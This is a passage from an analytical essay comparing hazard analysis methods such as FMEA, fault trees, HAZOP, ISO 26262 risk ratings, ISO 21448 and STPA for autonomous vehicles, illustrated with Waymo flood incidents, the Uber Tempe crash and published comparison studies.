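The method allows an engineer to add a row for the planning software with the failure mode "does not command a stop". But to call this a failure, the engineer must already believe that the software should command a stop, and they can't learn that from a list of parts. If the specification only required the software to slow down for water, the engineer would naturally write "does not command slowing" instead, and the software did command slowing.

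Khlaaf explains the difficulty more generally in a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Engineers developed FMEA and fault trees for hardware, whose parts break at random but at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same conditions cause the same failure until somebody changes the design. Waymo's estimate of 100% fits this description, since a random part failure would have affected only some of the cars. The company also left the cause blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on cars that drove at speed through freeway construction zones.

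Khlaaf concludes that these hardware techniques are unsuitable for AI-based systems. That is too strong for a whole vehicle, because brakes still wear out and cables still come loose. The conclusion is much more convincing for the decision software. Khlaaf does accept FMEA as part of a wider framework that also considers the behaviour of the whole system.

### Which failures have to combine?

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as "the car enters deep water", and lists what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all must be present. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until the tree ends in basic events whose probabilities somebody can estimate.

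For San Antonio, the top gate could be an OR gate with three branches: the car does not detect the water, detects it but does not command a stop, or commands a stop but does not manage one in time. These branches cover every possibility, so the failure that happened falls under one of them even if nobody on the team had foreseen it, which is an advantage over FMEA.

Analysts struggle to assign a probability to a missing rule because it has no failure rate. Its absence makes no difference on a dry road, but on a flooded one the car may drive into the water every time. If so, the probability of that branch is the probability of meeting deep water, which analysts cannot get from the failure records of sensors and brakes.

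AND gates raise a different problem, which the next flood illustrates. On 20 May, a storm in Atlanta stranded Waymo cars even though the new restrictions were in force. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, one empty car was stuck before the National Weather Service issued a flood alert and before Waymo's internal triggers took effect. In a fault tree, an analyst would naturally put the alert and the triggers under an AND gate, because the car is exposed only if both come too late.

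Suppose, purely for illustration, that each safeguard is too late in one storm out of 100. If the two are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one storm in 10,000.

Now suppose that some storms build up so quickly that they always defeat both safeguards. Let *c* be the probability of such a storm, and let *q* be the probability that a given safeguard is late for its own reasons in any other storm. The probability that both are late is

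*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*².

Each safeguard must still be late in one storm out of 100 overall, so *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* = 0.01. Once the analyst chooses *c*, this equation determines *q*.

| Share of each safeguard's late alerts that fast storms cause | Both late | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 storm in 10,000 | – |
| A tenth | about 1 in 925 | 11 times as often |
| Half | about 1 in 199 | 50 times as often |
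| All | 1 in 100 | 100 times as often |

Even when fast storms cause only a tenth of the late alerts, a calculation that assumes the safeguards are independent is wrong by a factor of 11. Neither safeguard has become less reliable, so testing each one separately would not reveal the error.

An analyst who thinks of fast storms can add them to the tree as a basic event, and the calculation will then be correct. But nothing in the tree shows that the event is missing. In Atlanta, the two safeguards also had a more ordinary link. Waymo told the local newspaper that weather service alerts were one of the inputs to its own monitoring (AJC, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). A burst water main on a sunny day could therefore defeat every weather-based safeguard at once, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding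 that weather did not cause.

### Guide words and the intent they start from

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured meeting, a method from the chemical industry, in which a team goes through a plant one element at a time. The team states what each element is meant to do, then applies a fixed set of guide words to that intent. If a pipe is meant to carry coolant to a reactor, the team uses "no", "less" and "reverse" to consider no flow, too little flow and backward flow. For each deviation, the team writes down possible causes, consequences and existing protection.

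Guide words suit software better than a list of parts does, because a team can apply them to information and decisions. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses a version of HAZOP called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), which focuses on the flow of information between components. The paper applies the guide words to a robot's services, which may include sensing, decisions and movements.

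For the San Antonio car, much depends on how the team words the intent before the meeting gets going. Here are four guide words applied to two versions of it:

| Guide word | Intent: slow down for standing water | Intent: stay out of water too deep to cross |
|---|---|---|
| No | Car keeps its speed | Car drives into deep water |
| Less | Car slows too little | Car stops partly in the water |
| Late | Car slows only after reaching the water | Car stops only after entering the water |
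| Other than | Car swerves instead of slowing | Car moves to another lane that is just as deep |

The accident of 20 April appears in the first row of the right-hand column but nowhere in the left-hand column, where a car that slows down for water meets the stated intent. The same people could use the same guide words with equal care and either find the accident or miss it, depending on how the intent is worded.

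The right-hand column also covers more of what happened in Atlanta. A video journalist for the newspaper was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times on one trip. The third time, under a bridge, the Waymo took the right lane, which had more water, even though cars in the left lane were getting through more easily.

### Severity, exposure and a disputed malfunction

In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, engineers list the car's functions and consider how each could malfunction. They pair each malfunction with an operational situation, such as turning at a junction, to form a hazardous event, and then rate the event.

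Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) set out the ratings in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure, the likelihood of the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability, the third rating, would take its worst value, C3, if nobody could intervene. A table in the standard converts the ratings into an integrity level from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D. Combinations of low ratings give "QM" (quality management), which means the function gets no integrity level.

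Suppose that a team accepts "drives into deep water" as a malfunction. The car in San Antonio was empty, but the next one might not be, so S3 seems right for severity. With S3 and C3, the integrity level depends entirely on exposure:

| Exposure | Integrity level with S3 and C3 |
|---|---|
| E1, very low | ASIL A |
| E2, low | ASIL B |
| E3, medium | ASIL C |
| E4, high | ASIL D |

The evidence on exposure is mixed. San Antonio's airport received 4.42 inches of rain on 20 April, its third-wettest April day on record, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, which suggests the situation is rare. But two Waymo cars had entered floodwater in the city within 16 days. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so a situation that arises once in a million trips would occur about every two weeks across the fleet. A team could therefore defend a low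 exposure rating for one car and still expect the fleet to meet the situation regularly.

Even a high rating would not have added the missing rule. If the function is "slow down for standing water", developing it to ASIL D makes the car slow down very reliably, but the car still drives into the water.

The team also assigns a rating only after agreeing that there is a malfunction to rate. Under ISO 26262, a malfunction is judged against the design intent. In the San Antonio case, Waymo's designers may have intended the car to stay out of deep water, in which case the software malfunctioned and the event belongs in the assessment. Or they may have misjudged which water the car could cross and intended it to slow down and proceed. The car then did what they intended, so the event falls outside the standard's definition of a hazard, even though the car still ended up in the creek. Waymo left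 the box in its filing empty, so either reading is possible.

American regulators do not have to choose between them. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA can treat a specific behaviour, a design defect or some other issue as a safety defect if it can link it to a pattern of losses. Waymo could therefore recall the cars without anyone deciding whether they had malfunctioned in the ISO 26262 sense.

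Khlaaf argues that safety engineering has to cover harm under either reading. ISO 26262 is meant for malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers the other cases. This division is reasonable as long as somebody does both analyses. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) reached a similar position for the shore stations that monitor ships. It derived three categories of hazard source, then identified the subject of ISO 21448 as a relevant addition.

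### Parts with no integrity level

The second half of the work is easy to skip for a part that the HARA has labelled QM. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm report a persistent belief among engineers that such parts cannot cause the kind of harm ISO 21448 covers. They use a hands-off driving feature to show why this is wrong.

The feature steers the car on motorways while the driver supervises. A machine-learning perception module helps decide whether the car is on a suitable road. In the example, the car is on an ordinary road that looks like a motorway and runs close to a real one. The module wrongly places the car on the motorway, the feature offers to take over, and the driver accepts. The car then calculates a bad path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

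Under HARA, the unintended activation scores S2, E2 and C2. Severe injuries are possible, but the situation is unlikely and the driver can normally cope, so the result is QM. The safety goal entry lists the event as not relevant to safety because the driver is responsible for using the feature on the right roads. Under ISO 21448, the remaining risk needs further assessment because the same severity and controllability scores are both above zero.

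This is a constructed example, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk would be unacceptable. It shows that a QM part can contribute to serious harm, but not how often one does. The result also depends on a single judgement. If the team had rated exposure E3 instead of E2, the standard's table would have given ASIL A, and they could not have set the part aside as QM.

### Hazard tables from 2026

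Engineers still apply these methods to autonomous vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves recommend FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, among other methods, for analysing an AI system, which is hard to reconcile with Khlaaf's verdict.

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) assesses a depot where delivery vans drive themselves between loading, washing and charging points. Sensors and computers in the building plan the routes. The analysis applies four guide words (loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent) to each of about twenty functional requirements. It identifies eight hazards, with integrity levels from QM to ASIL C. All the causes in its table are malfunctions, such as lost braking, unintended acceleration or faulty prediction, and all the outcomes are collisions with a pedestrian.

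One requirement is that the building's system have procedures for emergencies, including floods. Applying "loss of function" to that requirement would give a hazard, but the table has no entry for it. The table also has no entry for a yard full of stationary vans blocking the way out during a fire, although the vans must stop whenever they lose contact with the building.

The rule about losing contact requires a van to stop if communication fails for more than three seconds. Pandey and colleagues chose this limit on the basis that a van at 15 mph would travel 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. It would actually travel about 20 metres, so a van that obeyed the rule could travel twice the range of its sensors before it began to stop for the lost connection. Its own emergency braking might still protect a pedestrian. The guide words don't help find this error because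 it is in the requirement itself, and the table's entries for lost and delayed communication only cover departures from the requirement.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies HARA to SimLingo, a driving model that links vision, language and action. The assessment covers malfunctions of each function in nine operational scenarios, including changing lanes, overtaking, slowing down, stopping and reversing. Almost all of these describe what the vehicle is doing. Only the first, being at an intersection, describes where it is, and none mentions the weather or the state of the road. A flooded street would probably come under "slowing down", where the team would consider a malfunction during slowing, but in San Antonio the slowing worked.

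Some researchers have started to develop hazard analyses that don't have to begin with a malfunction. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) extends HARA to rare situations and combines it with a newer method, STPA. It instead starts from a context, treating hazard identification as a mathematical function that takes the context and returns hazardous states. This is an improvement, but the function cannot identify hazards in contexts that nobody has included in its input set.

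### How far can a team stretch the methods?

An experienced HAZOP leader might object that this argument underrates the team. Guide words are prompts for discussion, and nobody has to apply them literally. For the intent "slow down for standing water", a good team would take "less" to mean less than the situation requires, not just less than the specification. Somebody would then point out that slowing down doesn't help if the water is a metre deep. The team would rewrite the intent and identify the missing requirement before the car was on the road.

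The history of Waymo's cars strengthens this objection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that, in September 2025, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. A team that knew about this could have looked for other situations where the car slows when it should stop, and could plausibly have thought of standing water. Koopman and Widen had even used a sudden torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast as an example of conditions that an autonomous vehicle must handle. They also accept that existing hazard analysis techniques remain applicable. So it would be wrong to claim that established methods cannot find a route like the one in San Antonio.

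But each method leaves its decisive step to the team. Analysts have to word the intent before they can apply the guide words to it, choose the event at the top of the fault tree, suspect that one storm could defeat two safeguards, and think of water when listing the situations for the HARA. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* acknowledges that the results of SHARD depend on how creatively the analysts apply the guide words. A company that applies them literally has still followed the procedure. Koopman and Widen make a related objection to stretching the terms of a standard. They argue that the meaning should be clear from the standard itself, without separate guidance on how to interpret it.

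A team could work through every combination instead of relying on inspiration, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten functions, four guide words and the nine SimLingo scenarios give 360 questions. Adding ten states of the road, from dry to flooded, makes 3,600, and adding ten kinds of nearby road user makes 36,000. At five minutes each, those questions would take the whole team 3,000 hours of meetings, and the team would have to start again when the software changed. The flooded road is among the 36,000, but realistically the team would find it only if somebody guessed where to look. This supports the SASWG's cautious claim that accepted practice may be impractical for autonomous systems.

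Reviewers can also check every row in a finished hazard table without noticing that a row is missing. A partial remedy is to have two teams analyse the same system without conferring. If the first team finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, with 20 in common, the second has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, the total is about 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Engineers with the same training who use the same standard tend to overlook the same hazards, so the number still undiscovered is probably higher.

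## Do newer hazard analyses find more?

At least three newer approaches search for hazards without starting from a list of parts or a statement of intent. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid. ISO 21448 starts from conditions that expose a weakness in a system that is working normally. Environmental survey hazard analysis starts from whatever a robot might encounter. A team could identify the flooded road as a hazard with any of them, but there is little evidence on whether teams find more hazards this way in practice.

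### Accidents as a loss of control

Fault trees and FMEA mostly trace an accident back to something that broke. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA from a different theory, which attributes accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behaviour" (quoted in Diemert and Weber, 2023, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*). A broken part can cause a loss of control, but so can a wrong decision, a late signal, or conflicting orders from two controllers.

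The theory describes a system as a set of control loops. A controller sends commands to a process, sensors report the results, and the controller maintains a process model, which is a representation of the process it controls. This model can be wrong even when every part works. A train driver who thinks the rail is dry may brake too late on a wet one, even if the brakes work.

A controller can be a person, a piece of software or an organisation. This suits autonomous systems, because many existing methods fail to model hardware, software and people together. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) report in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* that experts raised this problem at two earlier meetings. Thomas lists flawed requirements among the causes that older techniques overlook in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements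 Generation and Analysis*. An example would be a requirement to slow down for deep water, with no requirement to stop.

### STPA's four steps on a flooded road

Analysts first list losses, such as a passenger's death, a destroyed car, or an ambulance blocked by a stranded vehicle. They then identify hazards, which Leveson defines as system states that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. One example is a car being in water too deep to cross. The definition does not require a malfunction, so analysts do not have to decide whether the car did what its designers intended.

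The second step is to draw the control structure. In a simplified version for a robotaxi company, an operations team uses weather alerts and reports from the fleet to decide where cars may drive. Driving software in each car uses sensors and a map to determine when to steer, slow down or stop. The motor, brakes and steering carry out the software's commands.

In the third step, the team takes each order and considers when it would be unsafe not to give it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon or continue it too long. Here are some results for two orders:

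| | Software orders a stop | Operations team closes an area |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Car drives on into deep water | Area stays open after a water main bursts |
| Given | Car stops in a fast lane because of a puddle | Passengers cannot get a car out of a flooding district |
| Too late | Car stops with its wheels already in the water | Downpour traps a car before the closure |
| Ended too soon | Car moves off while the water is still deep | Area reopens when the rain stops but the water is still rising |

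The San Antonio accident is in the first row of the left column, and the Atlanta accident is in the third row of the right column. An analysis of the car alone would have missed everything in the right column.

In the fourth step, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe order. The software might fail to order a stop because its process model shows the water as shallow, because no sensor measures depth, or because nobody wrote a rule for stopping. Its designers might also have relied on the operations team to keep cars away from floods. Each cause needs a different remedy. If the sensors cannot measure depth, for example, the company could require cars to treat water of unknown depth as impassable.

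This is a better result than a literal HAZOP on the intent "slow down for standing water", but it benefits from hindsight. Failing to order a stop is unsafe only in some situations, and the analysts have to identify them. A team thinking about pedestrians and other cars could fill in the same table without mentioning water. The choice of losses matters just as much. The team will find the hazard of robotaxis blocking fire engines if it lists delayed emergency crews as a loss, but probably not if it lists only collisions.

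The diagram can leave things out too. Diemert and Weber study self-adaptive systems, in which one part performs the system's task and a second part reconfigures the first while it runs. For example, the second part might retune a car's brakes in a way that makes them less effective on the current road. They found that earlier analyses looked for hazards in the first part and ignored the second, and they added a standard diagram to STPA so that analysts include both. They applied the extended method to three systems from the literature. This shows that the method is usable, but not that it finds more hazards than another method would.

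They also identify systems that no analysis can fully cover before entry into service, because these systems generate new configurations that nobody could list or prove safe beforehand. Such a system must assess each new configuration while it is running.

### Known and unknown scenarios

In ISO 21448, harm results from a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. The insufficiency may be present for years without consequence, until the condition sets off a hazardous reaction. In San Antonio, the insufficiency was that the car might slow but not stop, and the triggering condition was deep water on a road with a fairly high speed limit. Engineers can start with a known limit, such as a camera that cannot judge depth, and look for conditions that would expose it. They can also start with a condition, such as a flood or low sun, and work out how the system would react.

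The standard then sorts scenarios by whether anybody has identified them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Car slows for a shallow puddle and drives through | Flooded road, once the team knows that cars may not stop |
| Unknown | Situation that nobody considered but the car handles well | Flooded road, before anybody has thought of it |

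Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the function or restricting where it operates. They use analysis and testing to find unknown ones, which they can then deal with the same way. Finally, they have to argue that the remaining risk from both groups is acceptable.

"Known" describes the team's knowledge, so a scenario can change category while the car and the road stay the same. After the first Waymo car got stuck in San Antonio, the company presumably had enough information to classify flooded roads as known and hazardous. Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios directly, and the rate of discovery is only a rough guide to how many remain. A team that finds ten new triggering conditions in a month may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction.

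These categories help a team sort what it finds and remind it that the list is incomplete, but the team still needs a way to search. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* names HAZOP and STPA as the methods teams most commonly adopt for autonomous driving.

### Encounters outside the robot's task

*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes the frustrating series of meetings that led to environmental survey hazard analysis. The team was applying conventional guide words to a robot waiter at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The guide words drew attention to faults inside the robot, but the discussion kept turning to what the robot might run into. If the robot crosses a room too fast, the consequences depend on whether it hits a chair or a child. The guide words didn't prompt the team to consider the child, who was not ordering drinks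 and so was not in the description of the robot's task.

The team therefore separated mission tasks, such as fetching a drink, from non-mission tasks, which let the robot exist in a place without harming anyone. It suggested that non-mission tasks might make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do. Driverless trains have few non-mission tasks because they run on protected tracks.

To find non-mission encounters, analysts work through a classification of everything the robot might perceive:

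| Class | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else |
| Objects without a purpose of their own | Points, lines, surfaces and volumes, including fixed, movable and moving volumes |
| Agents | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, people |

For each item, they write down how the robot should interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong and what would reduce the danger.

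Dogramadzi and colleagues tested this in a 2011 workshop. One group of four spent less than two hours on the waiter and needed the researchers' help to complete the form. Another group, with no training in hazard analysis, worked on a search-and-rescue robot. The group listed water, mud and gravel as terrain features and the edge of a vertical drop as a line. Its proposed protections against the drop included hooks and an explosive bolt to anchor the robot. It is encouraging that the group identified water without a written rule about it, although a collapsed building naturally brings water to mind.

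Classifying by shape is weak because it omits an object's other properties. Yellow emergency tape is a line, so an analyst could well think of it, but its shape doesn't indicate its meaning. Fresh concrete is a surface, but the analyst still has to remember that surfaces can be wet.

Dogramadzi and colleagues argued that the main categories were complete, because everything in the environment is either background or an object. Harper had worked on the original method, but in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Harper and Caleb-Solly accept that the guide words have not been rigorously proved complete and that the number of combinations may make the method impractical. Most people in the later trials were robotics researchers and students, not safety practitioners. Completeness matters to Harper and Caleb-Solly partly for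 legal reasons. A British manufacturer that calls an accident unforeseeable may have to show this with objective evidence, and an informal checklist is weak evidence.

### Twenty-one students and three methods

The most direct comparison is a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using fault trees for one, FMEA for another and STPA for the third. They received two hours of training in each method before using it. Every group used every method so that a strong group's results would not all count toward one method. The experiment produced nine reports of software safety requirements, three for each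 method.

| Average of three reports | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The groups reported the most requirements with STPA, and the differences between all three methods were statistically significant. The students did not find STPA significantly harder to understand or use. The variety of requirements differed less between STPA and FMEA than it did among reports that used the same one of these methods.

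Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of everything there is to find, but they measure only the share of what the three groups reported. The three averages add up to 100%, so the total seems to count a requirement again whenever another group reports it. If all three methods did equally well, each would therefore score 33%. The scores also depend on each other, because one long list lowers the other two shares. With nine reports, this dependence makes the statistical tests less convincing, despite their small p-values.

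Although the groups took about 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA, they reported about 36% more requirements, so they were slightly more productive per minute. They were also close to the two-hour limit and might have found more with extra time. But the experiment counted requirements without weighing their importance, and none of the three systems was autonomous.

### Two analysts and one car

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a more even result with experienced analysts. One analyst applied STPA to a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does nothing. Another applied FMEA to the same system, including a version adapted to software, without seeing the STPA results. Neither had a time limit, and they roughly estimated that they took about the same time. The STPA list had 22 entries and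 the FMEA list had 21.

The article gives the overlap as 13 hazards, which would leave nine that only the STPA analyst found. Its own table shows something slightly different. Two STPA entries each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 matching FMEA entries correspond to only 11 in the STPA list. After merging the duplicates, the count is:

| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both analysts | 11 |
| STPA analyst only | 11 |
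| FMEA analyst only | 8 |
| Total | 30 |

The hazards that only one analyst found were significant. Three that only the STPA analyst found involved the car braking unnecessarily, which is how a "phantom object" can cause a rear-end crash. Only the FMEA analyst found a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which the analyst gave the joint highest risk score in the FMEA, and an attacker imitating one of the car's measuring devices. A company that replaced FMEA with STPA because of the Stuttgart experiment might have missed both of these hazards.

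If the two analysts' oversights were independent, the overlap of 11 implies a total of about 38 hazards, eight of which both analysts missed.

STPA explained the causes of hazards in more detail than FMEA. For many hazards, its analyst recorded delayed signals, missing signals and incomplete process models. But Sulaman and colleagues found no major difference in the types of hazard the two methods identified, and concluded that the methods complemented each other.

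They also point out that people who had developed or helped develop STPA carried out many of the earlier comparisons that favoured it. In one, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, the STPA team identified 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official documents. However, the team knew what the official analysis had already found and could concentrate on the rest. The later study has a different problem. It used only one analyst for each method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, while the STPA analyst had five years of research experience.

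### Old methods with new prompts

STPA's advantage over fault trees may come from its theory of accidents, or simply from prompts that direct attention to decisions and timing. If most of the advantage comes from the prompts, an older method with better prompts should perform about as well.

Hawkins, at the University of York, describes a version of HAZOP with separate guide words for perception, planning and action. The perception list includes "no", for an object that the system misses, and "non-existent", for an object that the system detects but that isn't there. The planning list includes a prompt for a relevant object that the software does not select. The perception prompts would not describe what happened in San Antonio, because the car detected the water. But the planning prompt could lead a team to consider water that the software detects but does not treat as a reason to stop.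 Hawkins presents the lists as guidance only, and says that how much detail to put in a scenario is still an open problem.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* used both kinds of method on a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. The team applied guide words to technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to interactions between the robot and its users. They report that many of the hazards came from premature actions, mismatched timing and people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. Both sets of prompts include "early" and "late", so the analysts could be expected to find timing problems. The mix of hazards is therefore a poor guide to what is most dangerous. The study also used the methods for different purposes, so it cannot show which would have found more.

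A better comparison would therefore have several teams use STPA and several others use HAZOP with modern guide words. Most published evidence compares STPA with fault trees or FMEA, which are easier to outperform at finding software hazards.

### No complete list to score against

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* seems to provide a decisive result. It combines STPA and the ISO 26262 risk assessment with a model of how one dangerous state leads to another, which could help with cases like the robotaxi that moved off after hitting a pedestrian. The combination guided 1,880 simulations of a car at a T-junction. The paper reports 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and test conditions, compared with 1% or less for traditional methods.

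The 100% figure can only describe coverage of a list of hazards that somebody has already drawn up, because the same paper says that nobody can identify all hazardous states in advance. The simulations varied the car's speed, the time left before a collision and the road's grip, but not the depth of water on the road.

Every comparison of these methods has this problem, because nobody has a complete list of hazards for a real system. Researchers can only pool what the participants found, so a hazard that everybody missed does not lower anyone's score. The length of the list also depends on how analysts divide up the hazards. One analyst might list "the car brakes without need" once, while another lists it three times, once for each component that could send a false braking signal.

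A longer list may not lead to fewer accidents either. Engineers have limited time to act on what they find, and 50 minor entries can distract them from a serious one. None of these comparisons followed a system into service to see whether the extra findings prevented accidents. Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving teams the design documents from before a known accident and checking whether they identify what caused it. The teams would have to be unaware of the accident, which would be difficult with a famous one. Alternatively, companies could file their hazard analyses with a regulator before launch, so that investigators could later compare them with any accidents.

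### Effort and the analyst's experience

A US government study of a lane-centring system, described by Hawkins, gives an idea of how much work a detailed analysis creates. The analysts applied seven guide words to each of 24 functions and identified 113 malfunctions. Using STPA on the same system, they identified more than 1,000 causal factors. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one malfunction can have many causes, but somebody has to deal with each cause. At ten minutes each, 1,000 causal factors would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, for a feature that only keeps a car in its lane. A team that releases software often would also have to decide which parts of the analysis each change affected.

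The search for causal scenarios is the most laborious step in STPA and the one with the least guidance. Hawkins calls it the most challenging part of the method and says that it relies heavily on engineering knowledge and experience, with no systematic way to do it. Sulaman and colleagues also rated this step as hard and the first two steps as easy. This reliance on experience may explain part of the difference between the two main studies. The students in Stuttgart had little experience, so clear prompts could help them a great deal. The veteran in the other study probably knew many of the likely problems already and could record them in whatever form the method provided.

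## What changes when no human is in charge on board?

Hazard analysis is easier when a vehicle has a driver, because the team can leave some hazards to that person. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly warn engineers not to offer "It's ok, the operator will prevent that" as the solution to every hazard. Without a driver, pilot or master on board, somebody has to assign each of that person's duties to software or to staff elsewhere.

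### Duties that standards leave to the driver

The driver's most obvious duty is to keep the vehicle under control when equipment fails. If the power steering stops working, the driver pulls harder on the wheel. ISO 26262 rates this ability, which it calls controllability, so engineers can at least see where their analysis depends on the driver.

The driver also judges whether conditions are fit for the journey, as a ship's master decides whether the weather is good enough to leave port.

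Obeying traffic law is the driver's job too, so standards for brakes or steering don't need to cover school buses. Koopman and Widen argue that engineers can't reduce this duty to a risk calculation. They imagine a study showing that cars which roll through stop signs at clear junctions have fewer rear-end collisions and are safer overall. Such a car would still break the law, and its maker could be liable for negligence if it hit a pedestrian its sensors had missed. They would therefore treat the law as a constraint on the car's behaviour, whatever the effect on total risk.

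An autonomous system also has no human in charge on board to deal with unforeseen situations. According to Alexander and colleagues, many engineers think of operators as people who follow procedures, but research on real work shows that following a procedure takes a lot of interpretation and judgement. A machine runs the same procedure without that interpretation and judgement. People also have to retrieve machines that get stuck, a task that planners often ignore. Recovering a vehicle with no crew can still be fatal, as when a British Army officer died in Afghanistan while trying to recover a downed drone.

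### One hazard, rated with and without a driver

Three controllability ratings count towards an integrity level. C1 means at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90% could, and C3 means fewer than 90% could.

Suppose a fault in lane-keeping software makes a car drift slowly towards oncoming traffic. A head-on collision could kill, so severity is S3, and cars spend much of their time on two-way roads, so exposure is E4. An attentive driver would feel the drift and steer back, so controllability is C1. The standard's table of integrity levels works like a sum of the three numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while anything lower gives QM.

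With an attentive driver: 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B.

With nobody to correct the drift: 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D.

The same change at lower exposures looks like this:

| Exposure, with severity S3 | Attentive driver (C1) | No driver (C3) |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | ASIL A |
| E2 | QM | ASIL B |
| E3 | ASIL A | ASIL C |
| E4 | ASIL B | ASIL D |

The E2 row is the most awkward for a company that converts ordinary cars into robotaxis. The original maker could properly have developed the function without an integrity level, but the same part now needs ASIL B. The evidence for that level may well not exist, because nobody had a reason to collect it.

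The standard also counts people other than the driver who could avert the harm, such as a pedestrian who can step out of the way of a slow vehicle, so an empty driver's seat does not automatically mean C3. C3 seems right in the lane example because an oncoming driver would have little time to react.

The C1 rating assumes that the driver is fit to drive and paying attention. That assumption becomes less reliable as the car does more of the driving.

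### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it and take over in an emergency. The following timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

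| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
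| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's previous locations, so it could not detect that the object was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber did train its operators to expect such pedestrians, so the company knew about the hazard and relied on the operators to handle it.

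The design relied on the operator again 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber held back braking for one second because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent manoeuvre, and it expected the operator to act if the danger was real. But the system did not alert the operator until that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian. The operator took about a second to turn the wheel after looking up, so the alert came too late to help.

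The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It identified the probable cause as the operator's distraction by a personal phone that was streaming a television show. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators contributed to the crash.

Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, so if a hazard had arisen at a random moment, there was about a one-in-three chance that the operator would have been looking away from the road. One trip isn't enough to rate all operators, but it is hard to justify a C1 rating, or even C2, for someone who looks away that often.

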